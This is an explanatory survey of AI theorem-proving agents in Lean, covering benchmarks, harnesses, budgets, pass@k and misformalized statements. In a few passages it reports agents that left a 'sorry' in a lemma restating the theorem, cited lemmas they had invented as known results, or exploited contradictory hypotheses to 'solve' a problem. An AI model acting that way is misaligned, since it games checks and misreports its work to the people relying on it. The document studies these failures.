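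One task comes from Shor's algorithm, which factors whole numbers. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies by a number x and keeps the remainder after division by N. For x = 2 and N = 15, this gives the cycle 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. Multiplying by 2 moves each number to the next place in the cycle, so a quantum state that combines all four numbers with equal weight stays the same. The theorem generalizes this to every allowed x and N, and to combinations that change only by a constant factor. It takes two lines in a textbook, but the Lean version has six explicit hypotheses, including that x is less than N and that the two have no common factor.

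Hypotheses can also restrict a theorem more than its author intended. Another task concerns a standard way to build one quantum circuit from several operations, each with its own label. The hypotheses can all hold only if every possible label is used, so the number of operations must be a power of two. For three operations, the hypotheses contradict each other, so the theorem holds trivially and is of no use in that case.

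GPT-5.5 did best of four models, solving 25 of the 36 tasks on algorithms and 26 of the 40 on information theory when it could consult a library of quantum results. Weighted by difficulty, its scores were 60.4 and 59.6 out of 100. They varied widely between fields:

| Field | Tasks | GPT-5.5's weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| States and operators | 10 | 70.1 |
| Circuits and algebraic algorithms | 16 | 81.9 |
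| Simulation, signal processing and learning | 10 | 29.0 |
| Quantum channels | 11 | 87.5 |
| Geometry, symmetry and distinguishability | 17 | 80.4 |
| Information measures and entanglement | 12 | 12.8 |

Each score comes from a single run with 30 minutes per task, and one hard task can shift a field's score by up to 15 points. Newer models would probably do better.

### What grows with the system

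In a larger system, an agent has more definitions to read. CLEVER barely tests this, because each problem concerns one small function. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes its theorems from whole Lean projects and gives the prover the project's definitions and lemma statements. FVSpec also draws on real projects. Its tests are typically about ten lines long, but where the researchers could trace the code a test uses, that code was typically almost three times as long.

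Programs with more loops require more invariants, and VeriContest measures this best, with up to 157 loop invariants in a single reference proof. Its original version uses Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs with an automatic solver, and the agent must supply the invariants and other hints. GPT-5.5 solved 13.82% of the problems with one attempt at each. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, for $1,792.

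These results aren't directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and could revise its proofs after seeing errors. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave it the 50 Verus problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed up to ten attempts at each. It solved 49, but only 18 on the first attempt, so revision matters a great deal. In the Lean run, the hardest theorems cost about three times as much as the easiest. For single functions like these, complexity now raises the cost of a proof more than the risk of failure.

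Real code also has more cases to check. Any addition might overflow, any list access might go past the end, and any division might be by zero. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tests provers on such code with AEGIS, a benchmark built from 2,045 Rust programs. The paper's prover, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5, had nearly solved several older benchmarks. It proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 AEGIS statements, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement.

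None of these benchmarks fully captures large software systems. AEGIS leaves out programs that keep a changing internal state between calls, and VeriContest leaves out decimal arithmetic and some common data structures. FVSpec includes messier code, but the Lean model omits much of that code's behavior.

### What happens to false claims

Most of these benchmarks give no credit for finding a bug:

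| Benchmark | What happens to a false claim |
|---|---|
| CLEVER | It stays in the benchmark as an impossible task |
| VeriContest | The designers correct it or discard the problem |
| VeriContest in Lean | An agent can hand it back with a reason, but this doesn't count as a solution |
| Quantum benchmarks | A disproof earns nothing |
| FVSpec | A disproof counts as a solution |
| AEGIS | The designers request false claims on purpose, and a disproof counts as a solution |

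VeriContest includes a problem only if someone has proved the program correct. If an agent fails to do so within 20 minutes, a human expert tries to help, and if there is still no proof after another 20 minutes, the designers discard the problem. This removes false claims, but also true ones that are hard to prove. In the Lean version, an agent that believes a theorem is false can return it with an explanation. This saves effort on an impossible task, but an explanation is weaker than a disproof because Lean doesn't check it. Every theorem turned out to be provable.

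Before the main CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues tested several provers on existing programs from CLEVER and a similar benchmark. The provers found errors in 23 problems. One prover, Aristotle, found errors by searching for proofs of the negation as well as of the original claim. The benchmarks gave no credit for this.

In AEGIS, one agent writes properties of a program, some meant to be true and others meant to be false. A property meant to be false might omit a precondition or contain an off-by-one error. A separate agent then tries to prove or disprove each property, and the result determines its label, whatever the first agent intended. If a property meant to be true turns out to be false, the cause may be a mistake in the property or a bug that the program's tests missed.

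## What the agent is given: tools, hints and budget

LeanCat is a set of 100 formal statements from category theory. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 12% of them with four attempts at each. The same model proved 59% in a single run inside the minimal agent that Requena and colleagues built. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget, and anyone comparing two scores has to check all three.

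The designer of a test has to settle at least these points:

| Choice | Sparse setting | Generous setting |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | None, the model writes the whole proof blind | Error messages after every change |
| Library search | None | A search engine for Mathlib |
| Web access | Blocked | Open |
| Length of a run | 40 turns | Several days and hundreds of dollars |
| Memory | The last attempt only | Running notes, or a store of proved lemmas |
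| Parallel attempts | One | A hundred or more |
| Hints | The formal statement alone | A proof in English, or formal lemmas |
| Direction | The agent must prove the statement | The agent may switch to a disproof |

### FormalProofBench

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in the same harness. Its 200 problems come from qualifying exams and advanced undergraduate and graduate textbooks. Of these, 56 are in real analysis, 34 in probability and 26 in functional analysis, and the other 84 range from number theory to algebraic geometry. Six experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each statement. The benchmark includes only problems whose proofs need nothing beyond Mathlib. All but a few sample problems are private, so that solutions don't end up in training data.

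The agent gets each problem in English and in Lean, but no proof. It has three tools. One searches Mathlib, one runs Lean code and returns the errors, and one submits the final proof. The agent has 40 turns and can make up to six tool calls in each. An agent that never submits gets no credit.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 67 of the 200 problems (33.5%). Gemini 3 Pro came next with 18.5%, and the weakest entrant solved 3%. Opus 4.5 cost $1.34 per problem and took 67 minutes on average.

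Agents most often wasted turns by repeatedly searching Mathlib for a lemma that didn't exist. Stronger models usually started running code early and searched only to fill a particular gap. Across models, though, running code correlated only modestly with solving problems. GPT-5 did fairly well with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and solved 4% of the problems.

Some failed proofs had the right plan. In one problem about schemes, the basic spaces of algebraic geometry, Opus 4.5 found how to relate the two maps in question, but Lean couldn't find a property that the proof relied on. GPT-5.2, a weaker model overall, stated the property explicitly and succeeded. In a problem about measures, Gemini 3 Pro applied lemmas about real numbers to values in Lean's separate type for nonnegative real numbers. Both mistakes concern Lean rather than mathematics. Ravi and colleagues give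 them as examples and don't count the failures of this kind.

### From 33.5% to 100%

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), as the benchmark is now called, lists 54 entrants as of October 29, 2026. Four of them solved every problem: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialized system from the company Logical Intelligence. Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.56 and took just under six minutes per problem.

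The problem set has also changed. Scores are now based on 100 private problems, another 100 are public, and Vals AI warns against comparing current scores with those from earlier versions. If the private problems all come from the original 200, Opus 4.5 solved at most 67 of them in March, and today's leaders solve at least 33 that it missed. Nine entrants score 95% or more, so ProofBench can no longer rank the best models.

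A low score may have little to do with mathematics. Many models use up their 40 turns without submitting anything, even though the harness shows a turn counter, starts warning them ten turns before the end and offers only the submission tool on the last turn. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% although nearly all the proofs it submitted were correct. The newer results also weaken the earlier advice about running code. Models with almost the same split between search calls and code calls now rank anywhere from near the bottom to near the top, and some of the strongest make few calls of any kind.

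Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that each model appears only once, at a reasoning setting that Vals AI chose. Two entrants ran outside the common harness. One of the two, Harmonic's Aristotle, scored 86%. It could search the web, because Vals AI had no way to turn this off, and it could write separate helper lemmas, which the ordinary models have to fit inside the proof. Aristotle solved 46 of the 60 problems on which it searched the web and all 40 of the others. It probably searched when a problem was hard, and that difficulty is a more likely cause of the failures than the searching.

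With a limit of $75 per problem, AlephProver solved 99 of the 100 problems, failing only on a theorem about the dimension of intersections. With a limit of $500, it solved that one too, for $113. AlephProver had also failed all three times Vals AI repeated the problem at the $75 limit, so the higher limit probably made the difference, not luck.

### One model in several harnesses

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested a planning harness on Lean-IMO-Bench, a new set of 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also ran a rival harness, Numina, with two choices of model:

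| Model | Harness | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None, 128 independent attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Numina, two runs | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as adviser | Numina, two runs | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LEAP, two runs | 25 | 17 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing the harness from Numina to LEAP more than doubled the total. Within Numina, changing the model nearly doubled it.

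LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. It writes an argument in English, translates it into Lean and revises it after each error. If that fails, it proposes some lemmas and writes a sketch that proves the goal from them, leaving `sorry` only in the lemmas. Once Lean accepts the sketch, LEAP treats each lemma as a new goal and repeats the process. It stores the goals and sketches in a graph. Proving every lemma in any one of a goal's sketches proves the goal. If several sketches share a lemma, LEAP proves it only once.

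Kung and colleagues summarize the improvement as a rise from under 10% to 70%. LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, which is 70%. Without a harness, Gemini solved an average of 4.6% of the basic problems and 0.2% of the advanced ones in a single attempt, but with 128 attempts it solved 7 of the 60, or 12%. LEAP also adds planning, feedback, library search and much longer runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

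Narrower tests separate some of these effects. On the basic set, one attempt followed by up to 20 revisions solved 11 problems, compared with 6 for 128 attempts without feedback. The specialized prover Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 3 without feedback and 2 with revisions, so error messages help only if the model can use them. Without lemma sharing between sketches, LEAP's results fell from 25 to 22 and from 17 to 12.

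LEAP also uses a second model to judge whether the proposed lemmas are easier than the goal. On the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, LEAP succeeded within two runs with the second model and failed in all eight runs without it. In one failure, the agent unfolded a definition and folded it up again, which reduced the theorem to itself, and Lean accepted the step because a theorem follows from itself.

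Requena and colleagues built up their simpler agent one part at a time. An agent that remembered only its last attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. It did better with a record of its last five attempts. Keeping short notes for itself worked better still, leading to 7% more proofs than the record did, at a 20% lower cost. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped too, but less than feedback or memory.

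The same harness can also help one model more than another. The Claude and Gemini models that Requena and colleagues tested performed almost equally well without the harness, but with it the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. One reason is that the Gemini models kept importing files that didn't exist or came from older versions of Lean and Mathlib. Bad imports made up 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only about 1% or less for the Claude models. A harness that wrote the import lines might have narrowed the gap considerably.

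The number of turns is a poor measure of an agent's budget because a model can think briefly or at length in each one. Requena and colleagues found that raising Opus 4.5's thinking limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens improved its results as much as doubling the number of turns, and cost less.

More tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom let their agent delegate work to subagents and gave it an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on the OEIS conjectures, neither had made a difference compared with a basic agent that had few tools. They included both anyway, in case newer models make better use of them.

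### Proofs and lemmas as hints

In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues measured how much guidance helps an agent. Their benchmark has 110 theorems, most of them from Wikipedia. They tested three models on 20 of the theorems, without web access, and presented each theorem in three versions. The first gives the agent only the formal statement and the definitions it needs. The second adds a series of formal lemmas leading to the theorem, and the agent must prove these lemmas but may change them. The third replaces the lemmas with a proof in English.

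Claude Opus 4.7 proved 8 of the 20 theorems from the statement alone, 14 with formal lemmas and 14 with an English proof. It used much more time and money with the English proofs, presumably because it first had to work out how to state each step in Lean.

With hints, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude, more slowly but at lower cost. Without hints, it kept working for much longer and solved more theorems than Claude had with the lemmas. Claude's poor result on bare statements therefore seems to come partly from stopping early, as the agents on AutoformBench did. Twenty theorems are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that a low score without hints may not reflect a lack of mathematical ideas.

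On Lean-IMO-Bench, a hint made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved the same number of problems in 128 attempts whether or not it was given a correct proof in English. The model had no compiler feedback in this test, so an attempt with an error in its Lean code failed even when the argument was right. Kung and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was writing Lean, not mathematical reasoning, and the result supports them. They also say that the model can already solve these problems in English, but their evidence for that is weak because they cite the score of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got only 17.6% on the advanced set.

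Hiding the textbook on AutoformBench also had little effect, but there the models could see error messages and seemed to know the mathematics already. An English proof can spare a model from finding the argument itself, so it helps most when the model doesn't know the argument and can get feedback on its translation. Formal lemmas help more because they break one long task into several short ones, so a score with lemmas mainly measures how well an agent fills gaps.

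### Counting attempts with pass@k

A benchmark's pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k independent attempts. Testers could estimate it by making exactly k attempts at each task, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. For one task, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

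where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n on record are all failures. If there are fewer than k failures, every draw includes a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A simpler method uses the 20% success rate directly and computes 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This underestimates the true value on average, because it can draw the same failed attempt more than once.

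A proof checker automatically identifies any correct proof among k attempts, so a user who runs k attempts can expect the pass@k success rate. In most other areas, pass@k overstates how useful a model is, because someone has to find the correct answer among the k attempts.

More attempts help only on problems that the model has some chance of solving. On the basic half of Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini solved six of the 30 problems when given 128 attempts at each. Its success rate averaged 23% on those six, and every attempt at the other 24 failed. If its overall success rate of 4.6% had applied equally to every problem, 128 attempts would have solved practically all 30.

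A few failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent can't solve a problem. In their additional experiments with GPT-6 Astra, Adamczewski and Bloom made between two and five attempts at each of 56 Erdős conjectures, all without success. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail five times in a row 77% of the time.

The pass@k formula requires independent attempts, but when an agent sees the checker's verdict, each new proof depends on the errors in the one before. The chance of success therefore changes from round to round. The agent also stops as soon as it succeeds, so its log never contains more than one success. For these reasons, Requena and colleagues count a whole run of up to fifty rounds as a single attempt. An agent on ProofBench can run Lean code more than 200 times before it submits, and its score is still a pass@1. To measure pass@k for such an agent, testers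 have to erase its memory and restart it for each attempt.

### One budget for two directions

If the agent doesn't know whether a statement is true, it also has to decide whether to spend its budget on proving or disproving it. Suppose it has $300 and would need $200 to prove the statement if it is true, or to disprove it if it is false. In a prove-only task with a true statement, it succeeds with $100 to spare. In a prove-or-disprove task, an even split leaves $150 for each side, and the agent fails either way. It does better to commit to the side it considers more likely, which succeeds as often as its guess is right, but it would need $400 to be sure of success.

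A real agent doesn't know these costs in advance, but it can start with whatever is cheap. Spending $20 on a search for small counterexamples would catch many false statements and still leave enough for the proof. Rózsa's schedule for magma equations similarly runs the quickest searches first. h1's rule against switching to a disproof on a hunch instead reserves most of the budget for proofs.

The two searches can also help each other, so money spent on the wrong side isn't always wasted. A failed proof can point to a counterexample, as it did for `FermatClaim`. Agents working in parallel can also try different answers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work on open problems. Erdős Problem 125 concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1 and one whose base-4 digits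 are only 0 and 1. It asks whether these sums keep making up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers. The task had a slot for the answer, `True` or `False`. At one point the agent's records held an earlier attempt with the answer `False` and a current plan with the answer `True`. The agent finally settled on `False` and proved it.

### The campaign on 353 Erdős statements

That proof was part of a larger effort, which Google DeepMind published in May 2026. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their strongest agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures then contained. They stopped after 3,000 episodes per problem, where an episode is one working session between a model and the Lean compiler. The agent settled nine of the statements, at a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to only seven problems, four of which they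 count as unambiguously resolved. In other cases the agent had settled a variant or only some of the parts.

Of the 492 OEIS conjectures, the agent proved 44, and Claude Opus 4.8 later settled 147. The model, harness and budget all differed, so it is unknown how much of the increase is due to the model. The two counts also may not be exactly comparable, because Tsoukalas and colleagues included a conjecture only after a manual review had found it correctly formalized and not already proved.

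They then asked whether their agent needed to be so complex. Their basic agent is just a loop between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Lean compiler, with notes carried over from one episode to the next. The strongest agent has subagents that share a collection of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks so that the more promising ones get more work. It can also send open goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or nothing.

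The basic agent also settled all nine statements that the strongest agent had settled. It cost two to five times as much as the strongest agent on two of the harder problems, including Problem 125, but about half as much on the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic loop with smaller Gemini models. A capable general model with compiler feedback was therefore enough for these problems.

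The nine problems were included only because the strongest agent had solved them, so the comparison is biased and can't reveal problems that only the basic agent would have solved. The basic agent also had 100 independent runs at each problem, while the strongest had ten larger runs. LEAP has since proved all nine with the same Gemini model, but it too worked from a list of problems known to be solvable.

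In failed runs, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left a `sorry` there. Telling it not to do this didn't help. LEAP's reviewer is meant to catch this flaw. In other runs, the agent relied on lemmas that it had invented but described as known results from the literature.

### What a price per problem includes

The figure of "a few hundred dollars per problem" covers only the problems the agent solved, not the 344 statements on which it failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the solvable ones was itself a large expense. Their comparison of agents also excludes the cost of AlphaProof, about $60 per problem, although they say including it would not change the outcome. ProofBench, by contrast, averages costs over all 100 problems, including failures.

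The cost per solution can depend heavily on which attempts are counted. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest solution to one of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom selected cost $47. Its benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts with Astra cost over $220,000 and solved five conjectures, or over $44,000 each.

Even a fixed dollar limit depends on the prices used to calculate spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it, so they used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. The researchers later recalculated every cost and excluded one success, the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, because it had cost $405. They couldn't correct what the agent had seen during the attempts.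 Its budget tool showed only about $160 when it had spent $300, so it paced itself for a longer run and might have worked differently with a correct reading.

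## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

Lean checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. A statement that fails to do so is a misformalization, and an agent can correctly prove or disprove it without resolving the intended problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level. The problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, the smallest members of N are 1, 2 and 5, while M starts with 2 and 5. The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where any difference below zero becomes 0. The expression b² − 4b + 5 then equals 5 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so N starts with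 5 and 10. This makes N a proper subset of M, the reverse of the correct answer.

### Faults that compile

Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so library authors had to choose values for cases that mathematicians leave undefined:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
```

Similarly, the square root of a negative real number is 0. These conventions make many proofs shorter, but they also make some familiar claims false. A textbook might say that the reciprocal of a real number is never 0, and trust the reader to exclude the reciprocal of 0. In Lean, 0 is a counterexample:

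```lean
theorem reciprocal.disproof : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, 1 / x ≠ 0 := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 (by norm_num)
```

A wrong number type can also change an answer. One benchmark problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. Its Lean version uses natural numbers, where division rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9. The answer to the formal problem is therefore 9.

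A missing condition can make a statement either false or trivial, depending on where it belongs:

| The missing condition limits | Without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "For every" in the claim | The claim covers more cases and may be false | 997 distinct points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints |
| "There is" in the claim | More objects qualify and the claim may be trivial | A group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p |
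| "For every" inside a hypothesis | The hypothesis demands more and may be impossible | If the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ for every positive n, then n divides a_n |

If the 997 points don't have to be distinct, they can all coincide, leaving only one midpoint. In the example about groups, a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup in which every element's order is a power of p. If p doesn't have to be prime, an agent can choose p = 1, and the subgroup then contains only the identity, so it is always normal. In the example about divisors, dropping "positive" extends the hypothesis to n = 0. Lean gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the hypothesis implies 0 = 2⁰ = 1, and anything follows. Dropping the same word made `FermatClaim` false, because there it limited the claim itself.

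Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that missing hypotheses usually make a problem easier, but the table shows that they can also make it harder. A missing hypothesis can also be harmless, as in the researchers' main example, a textbook exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", but the result still holds because `Classical.choice` provides the subspace that the exercise asks for in any dimension. The researchers say that it fails.

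A single statement can contain faults that have opposite effects. The original Lean version of the problem about 997 points also counted each point as a midpoint by pairing it with itself. For evenly spaced points on a line, this raises the number of midpoints from 1,991 to 1,993, so the claim becomes slightly easier to prove when the points are distinct.

Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot than a missing word. An early version of CombiBench contained an olympiad problem about an endless repeating word, whose shortest period is N. The author expressed "shortest" by saying that no M below N is a period. Here is the same mistake in a smaller theorem with an absurd conclusion:

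```lean
theorem shortest_period (W : ℤ → Bool) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ M : ℕ, M < N → ¬ ∀ i : ℤ, W (i + M) = W i) :
    2 + 2 = 5 :=
  (hmin 0 hN (fun i => by simp)).elim
```

The theorem compiles because M can be 0. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, which contradicts `hmin`. A language model used this contradiction to "solve" the olympiad problem without any argument about words. Requiring M to be positive fixes the statement.

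A formal statement can also omit part of the original problem. In 1983, the International Mathematical Olympiad asked contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. The usual miniF2F version requires only a proof of the inequality. Another miniF2F problem should require the value of f(4, 1981) for a function f defined by three rules, but the Lean version requires only a proof of a step toward the answer, that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3.

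Some problems are already wrong in the source, so a faithful translation would preserve the mistake. For example, the source of one of the 325 problems in ProverBench swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation.

### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such faults in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Different groups have corrected, split or ported these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in all. It produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate. The most important types were:

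| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may be cut off at 0 | 796 |
| Function such as a square root used outside its normal domain | 540 |
| Division of integers that drops the remainder | 538 |
| Axiom in the benchmark file | 199 |
| Counterexample to the statement | 79 |

These numbers aren't error rates, partly because some findings are counted twice. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements, sorted into different groups, and each contributes the same 74 findings. FormalMath also appears twice, once in full and once as a selection of 425 problems.

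Most findings are only warnings. For a division by b, a checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0. If it fails, it reports a possible fault, even if b can never actually be 0.

Half of the 398 certified findings are axioms in ProverBench files, and an axiom can be true. One that the researchers quote, that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, is correct. Such an axiom is still a problem because an agent can cite it instead of proving it.

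But the programs can't detect a fault if spotting it requires understanding the original problem, as when the formal statement leaves out part of it. They certified only five faults among ProofNet's 371 problems. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a Lean 4 version of ProofNet and excluded 31% of the problems because earlier work had found their formal statements faulty.

The number of faults also differs between versions of the same benchmark. An early Lean 4 port of miniF2F had 13 certified faults, while a corrected version from the company Harmonic had none. Papers often don't record which version they used, so two scores on "miniF2F" may come from different sets of statements.

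### Scores that are too low and too high

To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers they tested could only score zero. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Both are small models from 2025, and stronger ones would presumably gain more.

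Weakened statements raise pass rates. The provers' pass rates fell when the researchers switched from ProofNet to a version in which people had repaired such statements. The paper doesn't give the size of the drop.

Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 statements are false by mistake and the other 90 are faithful and true. If agents can only submit proofs, none can score above 90%. If they can also submit disproofs, a perfect agent scores 100%, but ten of its points come from disproving the mistaken statements. Allowing disproofs can also change a ranking. An agent that proves 80 statements and disproves all ten false ones scores 90%, ahead of an agent that proves 85 and disproves none. With proofs alone, the second agent would lead by five points.

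Now suppose that another ten statements are trivial by mistake, leaving 80 faithful ones. If an agent solves every trivial statement and, when allowed, refutes every false one, its scores would be:

| Faithful statements proved | Prove-only score | Prove-or-disprove score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 80 (10%) | 18% | 28% |
| 40 of 80 (50%) | 50% | 60% |
| 72 of 80 (90%) | 82% | 92% |

In the prove-only benchmark, the errors cancel out exactly for the middle agent, so its score does not reveal that a fifth of the statements are faulty. The errors also narrow the gap between the weak and strong agents from 80 points to 64. Allowing disproofs adds ten points to every score, so the gap stays at 64. A designer can avoid some of this confusion by reporting proofs and disproofs separately and comparing every disproof with the original problem before counting it.

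### What disproofs reveal and miss

A disproof can be more useful for warning a benchmark's designer that a problem may be mistranslated than for scoring the agent. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 geometry problems that Claude Opus 4.8 had translated into Lean with the help of the paper's software. Three experts judged by majority vote whether each translation was faithful. A prover based on GPT-5.6 Sol then had two hours to prove or disprove each statement, including those the experts had rejected.

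| Experts' judgment | Proved | Disproved | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |
| All statements | 145 | 45 | 10 | 200 |

The prover refuted 22 of the 157 statements that the experts had accepted. If the experts were right about the 43 they rejected, at least 65 of the 200 translations were faulty. The prover also caught 23 of those 43, so either check alone would have missed about a third of the 65.

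Formal statements of geometry problems are especially prone to missing conditions because readers take so much from the diagram. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the infinite line through B and C, on the segment including its endpoints, or strictly between the two points. All three versions compile. In a problem from the 2007 Olympiad, ABCD is a parallelogram, and the task is to prove that a certain line bisects the angle at A. The Lean version allowed a "parallelogram" whose corners all lie on one line, with B and C at the same point. The prover found a counterexample of this kind, in which the line makes an angle of 180 degrees with one side and 0 with the other. Once the researchers required that A, B and C not lie on one line, the prover proved the theorem.

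The set of 200 included 43 historical Olympiad problems. The prover proved 29 and refuted the other 14, then proved those 14 after experts repaired the formal statements. Shen and colleagues also tried the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, the benchmark on which LEAP solved 42 of 60 problems. Two of these geometry statements were false because of missing conditions, so no prover could have solved more than 58 of the 60 problems.

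As with programs, someone has to check each counterexample against the original problem. Degenerate counterexamples, such as the number 0 or points that coincide, often indicate a missing condition. The best way to confirm this is to add the condition and prove the repaired statement, as Shen and colleagues did.

Searching for disproofs can't expose a statement that is unfaithful but true. The prover proved 17 of the 43 statements the experts had rejected, and these made up about 12% of all its proofs. A benchmark would have counted each one as a success. A true but unfaithful statement can result from an extra condition, a missing part of the conclusion or contradictory hypotheses. An agent can test for contradictory hypotheses by trying to prove `False` from them. This would expose `shortest_period`, but not the claim about Sylow subgroups, whose hypotheses are consistent.

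### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 within hours. The problem is, roughly, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain fixed numbers. Erdős stated it in three papers but omitted an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known test of whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a sequence. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that nobody had noticed this before Aristotle's proof.

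Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization, but Bloom, who runs the collection of Erdős problems, called the proof correct and said that Erdős had asked this version in at least one source (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Bloom's account fits the facts better, since the condition was already missing from two of Erdős's papers. A reviewer who compared the Lean code with either paper would have found nothing wrong. Still, the proof did not solve the harder problem that Erdős had intended.

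A Lean proof can also faithfully state a real theorem other than the one readers associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of new results. About 290 of them came with Lean code, but Buzzard reports on his blog, Xena, that in around 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that some formalizations were unfinished.

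In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked one counterexample, while the papers also say that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, so the Lean proof would be complete for a benchmark task.

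In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related objection to OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so it can't confirm that the written argument is correct. This matters to people who want to rely on the written proof, but less for a benchmark, where any valid proof of the right statement should count.

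The risk of proving the wrong theorem is greatest when an agent writes both the statement and the proof. *From 67% to 97%* (GitHub user igorrivin, 2026) tested Aristotle in this way on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced complete proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its statements were correct translations. So for at least 30% of the problems, it proved a statement that mistranslated the problem.

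### How reliable the remedies are

Compiler feedback is a poor remedy because it mostly corrects a statement's form. In an experiment in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent that could see Lean's error messages produced more translations that compiled, but nearly half of the increase came from statements with the wrong meaning.

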